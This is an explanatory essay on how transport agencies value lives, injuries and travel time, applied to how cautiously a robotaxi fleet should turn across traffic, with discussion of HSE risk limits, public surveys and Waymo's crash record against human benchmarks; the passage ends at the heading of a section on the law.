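Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $14.2 million the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = what a person would pay ÷ the reduction in their risk of death

The payment in this example is invented, but the total is the current US figure for the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

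The figure applies only to small changes in risk. It doesn't measure what a particular person would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they own. Someone who would pay $142 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 probably couldn't pay $1.42 million to remove a risk of 1 in 10.

The standard theory of rational choice also gives a formula for it. Let w be a person's wealth and p their chance of dying. Let u(w) be the value of that wealth to them if they live, and v(w) its value if they die and leave it to someone else. The most they would pay for a tiny reduction in p, divided by the size of the reduction, is:

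value of a statistical life = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

The formula for the value of a statistical life divides how much better it is to be alive than dead by how much one more dollar matters. A dollar matters more to a poor person, so the formula produces a lower value for them even if they want to live just as much as a rich person does.

Attitudes to risk also affect the answer. Someone who follows Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² gives a small chance of death about twice its normal weight, and would pay about $284 where a risk-neutral person would pay $142. An agency that adds up dollar amounts is risk neutral about the total, but some of those amounts are what risk-averse people would pay for their own safety.

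### Where the official figures come from

American agencies mainly use wages to estimate the value of preventing a death. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,420 more a year than a similar, safer job, the workers who take it are accepting $14.2 million per statistical death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) used wage studies to reach $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since adjusted that figure for prices and real incomes. The department values a minor injury at 0.3% of a death, or about $43,000 today, and a serious injury at 10.5%, or about $1.5 million.

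Wage studies have a weakness here. Workers who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people, or may not know how dangerous their jobs are. They also get paid for the risk, unlike a pedestrian who passes a robotaxi.

To value a casualty, Britain's Department for Transport uses surveys of what people would pay for safer travel, then adds lost output and medical costs. Transport Scotland's *Table 9a Cost per casualty by severity for GB* lists the resulting values at 2017 prices: £1,897,129 for a death, £213,184 for a serious injury and £16,434 for a slight one. The American value for a death that year was $10.2 million, about four times the British one at the exchange rate of the time. Average incomes in the two countries differed by less than that, so much of the difference must come from method.

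Some of the British inputs are old. TRL, a British transport research company, pointed out in *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* that the willingness-to-pay method had not changed since 1997. The Department for Transport has described taking the medical cost of a death from 1984–85 data and scaling it up with GDP per head.

Australia also places a much lower value on a statistical life than the United States does. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends A$5.87 million, or roughly US$4 million. The same driving software could therefore pass a cost-benefit test in Melbourne and fail it in Phoenix, even if people in the two cities are equally afraid of being hit by a car.

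### The value of an hour

The US Department of Transportation values travel time as a percentage of hourly income that depends on the trip's purpose, mode and distance. In its *Cal-B/C Federal Comparison of Value Matrix* (2026), California's transport department (Caltrans) quotes federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. Time spent waiting for public transport counts double, because people dislike it more than time on board.

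To estimate how much people value travel time, Britain's Department for Transport commissioned a survey of hypothetical choices. Observing real choices, such as between a toll road and a slower free one, would be preferable, but good data on them is hard to collect, according to the department's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025). Someone who finds a 30-minute trip for £4 and a 20-minute trip for £6 equally attractive values ten minutes at £2, or an hour at £12.

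The Department for Transport's *Understanding and Valuing Impacts of Transport Investment* gives the results of a study conducted in 2014 and 2015. At 2010 prices, commuting time was worth £10.01 an hour and other non-work time £4.57. Business travel by car was worth £10.08 an hour on trips of up to 50 km and £25.12 on trips of over 100 km. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2025) confirms that its values still come from that study. For future years, analysts raise them by 1.5% a year on top of inflation (Department for Transport, *Forthcoming change*, 2026).

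British officials therefore count a commuter's hour as worth more than twice a shopper's, but they count the two people's lives equally.

### Why everyone gets the same value

Agencies know that willingness to pay for safety varies. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist whose wage studies have shaped American practice, has found that this willingness rises with income and tends to peak in middle age. Smokers, who presumably mind risk less, accept dangerous work for less extra pay.

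The main reason for ignoring these differences is to treat people equally. If regulators used personal values for robotaxis, and willingness to pay rose in proportion to income, the fleet would drive faster past poor people because they were poor. Suppose the riders earned three times the average and the people the cars might hit earned half the average. The riders' time would be valued at $60 an hour instead of $20, and the lives of the people at risk at $7.1 million each. In the turn example priced below, the bolder setting would then have benefits greater than its costs even if 12% of the added crashes killed somebody, compared with 1.4% at standard values.

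A single value is also easier to use, because a car can't detect a pedestrian's income and few people would want it to. NZIER, a New Zealand economics institute, adds that a single value is more efficient. If one programme spends $20 million to prevent a death and another could prevent one for $2 million, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives.

US agencies have tried varying the figure by age, then abandoned the changes. In one 2003 analysis, the Environmental Protection Agency tried a value 37% lower for people over 70, but dropped it after protests. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its value for children in 2024, to as much as $26 million, but returned to one value for all ages in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reported.

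Australian officials also publish a value of A$253,000 for each year of life. If they applied it to individuals and discounted future years at 3%, a child with 75 years left would count for about A$7.5 million and a pensioner with 12 years left for about A$2.5 million. An engineer could use such figures to justify slower driving near schools and, by the same reasoning, faster driving near care homes.

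The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against a single value. In articles from 2004, he argued that the theory behind willingness to pay supports different values for different people and kinds of risk. If a rule makes everyone pay $142 for a reduction in risk that a poor person values at $71, that person is $71 worse off by their own judgement. Viscusi has similarly argued that regulators could use a higher value for air safety, because air passengers have above-average incomes and pay for the safety through their fares.

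Critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reply that willingness to pay partly measures ability to pay, and that an agency shouldn't build existing inequality into decisions about who lives. Sunstein himself acknowledges that his argument depends on the people who get the protection also paying for it. If somebody else pays, a poor person gains when the agency puts a high value on reducing their risk.

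That limit matters for robotaxis because the people who lose time to a cautious car are often not the people it protects. Sunstein's argument could justify asking what riders would give up for their own safety, but it doesn't justify protecting a poor pedestrian less.

### Distributional weights

An analyst can instead keep people's actual willingness to pay and give more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. In 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to allow such weights. It suggested this formula:

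weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^1.4

People on half the median income get a weight of 2.64, and people on twice the median get 0.38. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, the poorer group's value of a statistical life rises from $7.1 million before weighting to about $18.7 million after, and the richer group's falls from $28.4 million to about $10.8 million. The standard $14.2 million lies between the two weighted figures, so using one value for everyone already makes much of the adjustment that weighting would.

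In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the 2023 circular, which included income weights, and reinstate the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but has no such weights. The 2003 version was still in place going into 2026. British officials are still studying weighting, and Batley (2026) covers it in research for the Department for Transport on who ends up with the benefit of faster journeys.

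Income weights would do little for pedestrians as a group. They would help a poor pedestrian, but a well-paid pedestrian would count for less than a poor rider, even though only the rider booked the car.

### Pricing the turn

In the invented example of a turn across traffic, switching from six-second gaps to five-second gaps saves about 2,220 hours a week and adds 0.15 crashes. At an assumed $20 an hour, the time saved is worth about $44,400, or about $296,000 per added crash. The fleet should take the five-second gap only if an average crash costs less than that.

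On the American scale, $296,000 is about seven minor injuries or a fifth of a serious one. The answer therefore depends heavily on how bad the crashes are. Suppose 96% of non-fatal crashes cause one minor injury and 4% cause one serious injury, which works out at about $100,000 each. If every fatal crash kills one person, the average cost is:

average cost of a crash = $100,000 + $14.1 million × the share of crashes that kill

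A six-second gap is the better choice if more than about 1.4% of the crashes are fatal. Fewer than 1% of police-reported crashes in the United States are, so the five-second gap might well be better. But a robotaxi turning into a side street can hit a pedestrian, and those crashes are much more likely to be fatal than a collision between two cars in slow traffic.

Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

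| Assumption | Break-even cost of a crash | Fatal share above which six seconds wins |
|---|---|---|
| One rider per car, time at $20 an hour | $296,000 | 1.4% |
| Time at $21.80 an hour | $323,000 | 1.6% |
| Half the cars are empty | $148,000 | 0.3% |
| One driver waiting behind each car | $593,000 | 3.5% |
| Four drivers waiting behind each car | $1.48 million | 9.8% |
| Three times as many added crashes | $99,000 | Six seconds wins even if nobody dies |

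The result depends heavily on how many cars are waiting behind the robotaxi and barely on the official value of time. By this reasoning, a fleet should accept shorter gaps in traffic on a busy street than on a quiet one, if the crash risk is the same and the drivers behind get through sooner. Often they won't get through sooner, because each of them also has to wait for a gap.

Waymo's cars often drive empty in California. When an empty car waits, the company loses some vehicle time, but no rider loses anything. An analyst could reasonably conclude that empty robotaxis should drive more cautiously than ones carrying riders when nobody is behind them.

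Replacing the driver has a similar effect. British guidance values a taxi driver's time at the cost of employing them, so a shorter gap saves both the driver's and the passenger's time in an ordinary taxi, but only the passenger's in a robotaxi. If the two people's time were worth about the same, the break-even cost would be about twice as high for the ordinary taxi, and the robotaxi should drive more patiently.

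The last row is the most worrying for engineers, because they know the added crash risk less precisely than anything else in the calculation. An error in that estimate too small to detect in several weeks of driving would reverse the answer.

British values give a close result. Transport Scotland's *Table 10* puts the average cost of an injury crash on built-up roads in Scotland at £186,515 in 2023 prices. If we raise the British time values by roughly 40% for inflation since 2010, the break-even crash cost is about £207,000 for commuters and £95,000 for riders on other personal trips. Commuters would therefore get the five-second gap and the other riders the six-second one. But this assumes that every crash injures someone. When Transport Scotland includes crashes that only damage property, the average cost falls to £12,491, and the five-second gap is clearly better for both groups. The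 most important number in the calculation is therefore the share of crashes that injure someone, which a company leaves out if it reports both kinds together.

At $20 an hour, eight seconds is worth about 4.4 cents. The US Department of Transportation values every hour at the same rate, however small the pieces, although in 1997 it discussed the view that people can use a large block of time but have little use for a small one. A constant rate seems right for a fleet, because eight seconds on each of three turns can occasionally decide whether a rider catches a train. Anyone who dismisses eight seconds as too small to matter would have to explain why the extra crash risk of 1 in 6.7 million isn't too small as well.

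Using the break-even point is also a choice, because it gives a dollar of safety the same weight as a dollar of time. Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule instead requires more safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Because the cost-benefit calculation uses averages, it also gives no extra weight to correlated failures.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose an average crash costs $240,000, which is roughly right if 1% of crashes are fatal. The five-second gap then adds $36,000 of harm a week and passes the test. Suppose also that riders bear a third of the harm and that nobody is waiting behind the cars.

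| | Time gained per week | Harm added per week | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | $44,400 | $12,000 | +$32,400 |
| People outside the cars | $0 | $24,000 | −$24,000 |
| Everyone | $44,400 | $36,000 | +$8,400 |

An analyst who reports only the bottom row would recommend the change. Economists usually defend this by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here the compensation would be about seven cents a ride. But cost-benefit analysis doesn't require anyone to pay it, and it would be hard to know whom to pay, since most people exposed to the extra risk never find out.

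Officials can show how effects differ between groups if they plan to. In *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal*, the Department for Transport tells analysts that accidents affect both users and non-users of a transport scheme, and that they should calculate how these effects are distributed where appropriate. The department also warns, in its guidance on user benefits, that analysts interested in a particular group have to separate it in their forecasts from the start. For a robotaxi fleet, this would mean recording who was hurt in each crash and whether they were inside the car.

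A company weighing only its own costs and benefits would get a different answer again. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes the costs of workplace injuries separately for individuals and employers. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, HSE cautions that figures for one group alone are not normally suitable for judging whether a policy benefits society. A robotaxi company that counted only its repair bills, legal costs and fares would be making that mistake, because it would leave out an injured pedestrian's pain and the time lost by drivers behind its cars.

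### What governments have analysed so far

Published analyses of automated driving mostly cover whether and how to allow the cars on the road. The Department for Transport's *Regulatory framework for the safe and responsible self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* (2022), the impact assessment for what became the Automated Vehicles Act, compared a full system of regulation with a reduced one, an updated code of practice and doing nothing. It did not quantify the costs or benefits of any new option. Officials were still "confident the net benefits are positive" because the law would permit driverless services without forcing anyone to run one. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer, accepted this for the time being in its opinion, *Regulatory framework for self driving vehicles* (2022), and expected further assessments with the detailed rules.

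Australian governments have quantified more. *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018) scored several regulatory options on road safety, uptake, cost and flexibility. PwC later did a cost-benefit analysis of four ways to regulate automated vehicles once they are in service. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *The economic impacts of connected and automated vehicles* (2021) put values on crashes and travel time, but it used them to estimate what the country would gain as more of the vehicles appeared.

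The closest British example covers vehicle safety technology in general. TRL's *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (2024) counted both casualties and journey time from 2025 to 2039, so it could in principle capture both effects of a feature that saves lives by slowing people down. It discounted what people would pay to avoid casualties by 1.5% a year and everything else by 3.5%. At those rates, £1 of that safety benefit ten years away counts as 86p and £1 of saved time as 71p, which favours caution in long-lived equipment. The difference in rates would hardly affect a choice between gaps, because the crashes and the saved time occur at about the same time.

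None of these analyses puts a price on driving style, such as a longer gap or a wider berth for a cyclist. Britain may come nearer to doing so as it writes its safety principles for self-driving vehicles. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, officials ask the public which costs and benefits to consider. They argue that a standard above the careful and competent driver would delay deployment and its safety benefits. They also mention a respondent who feared that over-cautious cars would provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. An analyst could estimate this cost of caution, but only with crash and delay figures for the same software at different settings, which only the companies can currently produce.

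## How safe is safe enough for people who did not choose the risk?

Cost-benefit analysis counts a small risk of death the same whether someone chose it or had it imposed on them. Many people think the difference matters. A rider who books a robotaxi accepts some danger in exchange for a trip, while a cyclist on the same street did not choose the risk. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it, and British regulators have set numerical limits on the risk that anybody should have to bear.

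### Starr's thousandfold gap

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public would accept. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error, so the risks people already lived with were a guide to what they would accept. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit per person. For activities people chose, such as skiing, he measured the benefit by what they spent on them. For those they didn't choose, such as electricity generation, he estimated how much the activity added to their income.

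People seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Taken literally, this ratio would limit the risk a robotaxi poses to a pedestrian to a thousandth of the risk its rider accepts. No ordinary car could meet that standard, because a crash hurts a pedestrian far more than a rider.

The figure is a weak basis for a rule. People may live with a danger without accepting it, because they don't know about it or can't escape it. Other researchers reworked Starr's data in 1975, and their results depended heavily on how they handled the numbers. Some of his involuntary risks also differed from skiing in other ways, such as being new or able to kill many people at once, so choice alone may not explain the gap.

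### Dread and control

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly. In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. But they accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

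The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people choose it, whether they can control it and how well scientists understand it. These ratings mostly reflected how much people dreaded the risk and how new or poorly understood it seemed. Both factors helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

One civic group can't represent a country, but a more varied group of Americans ranked the risks in nearly the same order when researchers repeated the exercise almost 40 years later. Dread had become more important and more closely tied to whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable.

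A robotaxi fleet does badly on several of these characteristics for someone crossing the road. The technology is new, the pedestrian can't control it, and one software error could affect every car. It's less clear what a planner should do about this. Better information might help more than slower cars if people dread robotaxis because they overestimate the crash rate, but it won't remove the objection if they dislike having no control over a machine somebody else hired.

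### Britain's limits

Regulators can also cap individual risk, whatever the benefit to everyone else. Britain's best-known version began with nuclear power stations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

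HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended this approach beyond the nuclear industry. It set the upper limit at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest. For both groups, a risk below about 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. The tenfold gap between workers and the public is much smaller than Starr's thousandfold gap.

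HSE doesn't apply these limits to driving, but we can work out what they would require. A fleet's average yearly risk to a resident is its deaths per mile multiplied by the miles it drives per resident each year. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year in a city of 800,000 people, which is 125 miles per resident. If robotaxis did all the driving in the United States, they would cover about 9,600 miles per resident each year. The table shows how many miles the cars would have to average per death they were involved in to meet the limits.

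| Yearly risk to the average resident | Fleet drives 125 miles per resident | Fleet does all the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (upper limit) | 1.25 million miles per death | 96 million miles per death |
| 1 in a million (broadly acceptable) | 125 million miles per death | 9.6 billion miles per death |

Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. The smaller fleet could therefore be about 64 times as deadly as human drivers and still stay within the upper limit. A fleet that did all the driving would have to be slightly safer than human drivers to stay within the same limit, and about 120 times safer for its risk to count as broadly acceptable.

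A yearly limit on risk becomes stricter per mile as a fleet grows. It would have to cover all the fleets in a city, because several companies could each stay below it while their combined risk exceeded it. Protecting the average resident would also not be enough, because a school crossing guard who meets 50 times as many robotaxis would need the cars to be 50 times safer to face the same yearly risk.

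### What ALARP adds

Below the upper limit, the ALARP rule can be stricter than cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no fixed ratio at which a safety measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it has pointed to factors from about 2 for low risks to the public to about 10 for high ones.

ALARP could reverse the earlier result for a turn across traffic. The five-second gap passed the cost-benefit test because waiting for a six-second gap cost riders $44,400 of time a week and prevented only $36,000 of harm. But that cost is only about 1.2 times the benefit, which is hardly gross disproportion, so ALARP would favour the longer gap.

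The size of the risk suggests the opposite. Five-second gaps added about eight crashes a year. If 1% of those killed somebody and all of them happened in our city of 800,000, the average resident's risk of death would rise by about 1 in 10 million a year. That's far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Inspectors wouldn't normally press for more precautions at that level, although employers would still have a legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones. The British approach could therefore correctly be used by a company that points to the tiny risk or by a pedestrian who points to how little the precaution would require.

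HSE treats large accidents separately. It suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. A flaw in a shared driving policy might kill 50 people in separate crashes, which a limit on single accidents would not cover.

### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu used HSE's distinction between tolerable and broadly acceptable risks in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked 499 people in China whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable, with each person judging either human-driven or self-driving cars. They compared the risks that had the same level of acceptance in both groups and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to find the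 risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

In three studies with a total of 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021). The researchers attributed this to two biases, a distrust of algorithms and most drivers' belief that they are better than average. Attempts to correct these biases had little success.

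Michael Nees found the second bias in an online sample of American drivers in 2019. Most thought they drove more safely than average, and most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed they were themselves. They wanted this level of safety before they would ride in the cars, buy one, or allow them on public roads. The answer about public roads is the most relevant here because it concerns cars that other people will use.

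Some drivers who think they are safer than average may be right. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths have a crash rate 56% of the average, so a self-driving car that matched the average would crash more often than most people do.

A company can't determine from these surveys how cautiously its cars should drive, because they measured how safe people want the cars to be but not how much extra waiting people would accept in return. Someone who wants a hundredfold improvement when no trade-off is mentioned might settle for less after waiting behind a cautious robotaxi. The surveys also mostly treated people as possible customers, and pedestrians may give different answers.

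### What the crash records show

Waymo has the only large robotaxi fleet with a detailed public record of both crashes and miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) notes that other companies operating in the United States don't release their mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash.

The main study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

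By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, and Waymo had updated its figures. The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Waymo's crash counts as if the human rates were known exactly.

| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
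| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

The cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. By the first measure, they are between five and six times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the tolerable standard in Liu and colleagues' survey if that standard applied to injuries. They are still far from a hundredfold improvement.

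We know less about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Based on figures in an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), human drivers on similar roads are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's first 220 million miles. Waymo was involved in two, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 14% of the time.

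Teoh and colleagues, who work with IIHS, used a different method from Waymo's. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers often didn't report theirs to anyone. So the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes might have been serious enough for that. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

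That's strong independent evidence that the cars crash less overall, but it doesn't show that they crash less with each type of road user. Only one of the crashes involved a pedestrian, and only three involved cyclists. The cars' rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger dataset makes it unlikely that they are much more dangerous, but the analysis of that dataset comes mainly from the company itself.

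Waymo's cars were also rear-ended an estimated 40% less often than human-driven ones, though the interval just includes no difference. This is some reassurance for people who fear that cautious cars get hit from behind because they brake unexpectedly. Still, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has only 48% fewer of these injury crashes than expected from human drivers, but 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

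Empty cars complicate comparisons with human drivers because nobody inside them can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crash reports from all the American operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

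Having fewer people on board is a benefit, but it doesn't protect anyone outside the vehicle, so the counts of injured pedestrians and cyclists are better evidence of the risk to them than the overall injury rate. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82% too.

### Safer than which driver?

Even the average driver is hard to define. Waymo compares its cars in San Francisco with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27. One reason for the gap is that Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries, which raises the human rate by almost half. Another is that Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer for judging safety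 on those streets, but it makes the result depend on how well the company adjusts for location.

The two studies also count Waymo's injuries differently, so comparing one study's robotaxi rate with the other's human rate isn't valid. Using their own methods, Waymo puts its injury crash rate in San Francisco 90% below the human rate, and Teoh and colleagues put it about 76% below.

Researchers can also use a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern safety features. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these cars and 92% fewer than human drivers in general, so the stricter benchmark barely changed the result.

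An attentive, sober driver would be a tougher comparison than the average driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a fleet "safe", because the human rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose such driving accounts for 20% of miles and 60% of injury crashes. Everyone else then has injury crashes at half the average rate per mile, so a fleet with 82% fewer than average would have only 64% fewer than those drivers.

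That would still be a large improvement, but the split is invented because nobody has the real figures. Waymo compares its software in simulation with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers on real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. British law also uses a careful and competent driver as its standard, rather than an average one.

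### The New York comparison

In July 2026 a transport programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans argued in a report that robotaxis should be compared with the professional drivers they would replace. They compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but one and a half times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody.

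The second claim, which made headlines, rested on three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. The report's confidence intervals were 0.003 to 0.040 serious crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet, so the data couldn't show which was safer.

One of the three crashes shows how little such a count can reveal about driving style. According to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human-driven Tesla hit the queue at 98 mph. The Tesla struck another car, killing someone inside, and that car bumped the Waymo, so more patient software wouldn't have helped.

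The definitions were a bigger problem. An opinion article in City Journal noted that the for-hire figures seemed to include only life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries, a much narrower category than the one for the city's other vehicles. For-hire drivers had 16 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, and 15 of those were fatal. That would mean they almost never caused a serious injury without a death. For all vehicles in the city, there were about 13 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody for every fatal one.

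City Journal applied the citywide ratio to the for-hire fleet and estimated that the fleet had about 190 serious crashes, which would make Waymo about eight times safer. This estimate is also shaky, because the citywide category includes injuries such as concussions and fractures, and Waymo's three crashes may have met a stricter definition.

The researchers later retracted the safety comparison in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. An editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) records the retraction. On the report's page, Open Plans now calls Waymo's preliminary record encouraging but says the company needs more miles in more conditions. It still argues that cities should require a comparison with for-hire drivers.

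That request is reasonable despite the failed calculation. If a robotaxi replaces an Uber, pedestrians can better judge how their risk will change from the Uber driver's record than from the average driver's. Professional drivers may not be a higher standard, though. City Journal says that, in the report's own data, New York's for-hire drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other drivers. The benchmark also doesn't determine how much risk a fleet should take, since a fleet could be safer than every taxi driver in the city and still skip a cheap precaution.

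### The cost of waiting for better cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Starting earlier saved more lives in almost every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, because safer cars replaced human drivers sooner and improved with experience on the road.

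Waymo uses this study to answer people who want the technology perfected first. Zipper (2026), who is sceptical of the industry's safety claims, describes a stronger version of the argument, which implies that regulations holding back the cars are in effect killing people.

A fleet can reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians a year. Robotaxis that killed 20 people in cars and 50 pedestrians would save 30 lives, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. In Waymo's record, injuries to pedestrians have fallen by more than injuries overall. Another fleet could still increase the risk to pedestrians, and detecting that would require separate figures for each type of road user.

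The model also assumes that the public lets deployment continue. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged another in 2023. A company that imposes more risk on people outside its cars may therefore lose the chance to save lives later.

Kalra and Groves compared having a fleet with having none, but a company choosing how large a gap in traffic its cars should wait for can deploy them either way. Their argument still applies if more cautious driving causes riders to leave. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human drivers in its benchmark. If a more cautious setting cut Waymo's rate by 10%, but the slower trips sent more than about 2% of the fleet's miles back to average human drivers, injury crashes would rise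 overall. If those riders took the bus instead, the more cautious setting might still be safer.

### What a crash average can't show

A fleet's crash rate depends on how well its cars detect their surroundings, how quickly they react, where they drive and how much risk their software allows. A fleet with excellent sensors could pull into small gaps in traffic and have the same crash rate as a less capable fleet that always waits for larger ones.

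Waymo says it judges whether its cars are safe enough before it releases software, using internal acceptance criteria. It describes the crash record as a later check on that judgement, not as proof. It pools crashes from different software versions because splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons, but pooling makes it hard to tell whether the crash rate changed when the cars became more assertive in 2025.

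The independent studies are of limited help because they mostly cover the earlier, less assertive cars. Teoh and colleagues' data ends in December 2024, and so does the data Jang used to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In Jang's analysis, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. That might reflect more cautious turning, but a smaller share of crashes doesn't necessarily mean a lower crash rate, and the result depends partly on how a language model classified the companies' reports.

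Almost four-fifths of the miles in Waymo's own June 2026 figures came after the 56.7-million-mile study, which allows a rough comparison. If the assertive software had been much more dangerous to people outside the cars, the reductions should have shrunk. Instead, the reduction rose from 92% to 93% for pedestrians and from 82% to 86% for cyclists, and stayed at 82% for motorcyclists. This counts against a large increase in danger, although the fleet also expanded to new streets and changed its software in many other ways.

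A smaller increase could easily go unnoticed. If a bolder policy caused 20% more injury crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, the company would need to drive about 640 million miles with each version of the software, more than twice its total mileage by June 2026. Detecting a 20% rise in crashes that injure pedestrians would take about 17 billion miles with each version.

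The fleet's operator can measure how aggressively its cars drive without waiting for crashes. The cars pull into gaps in traffic, pass cyclists and approach crosswalks millions of times a week, and their sensors record how much room they leave. An outside researcher with this data could compare two versions of the software within days, but the public crash files don't include the measurements.

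## What does the law require, and what does it leave to the company?

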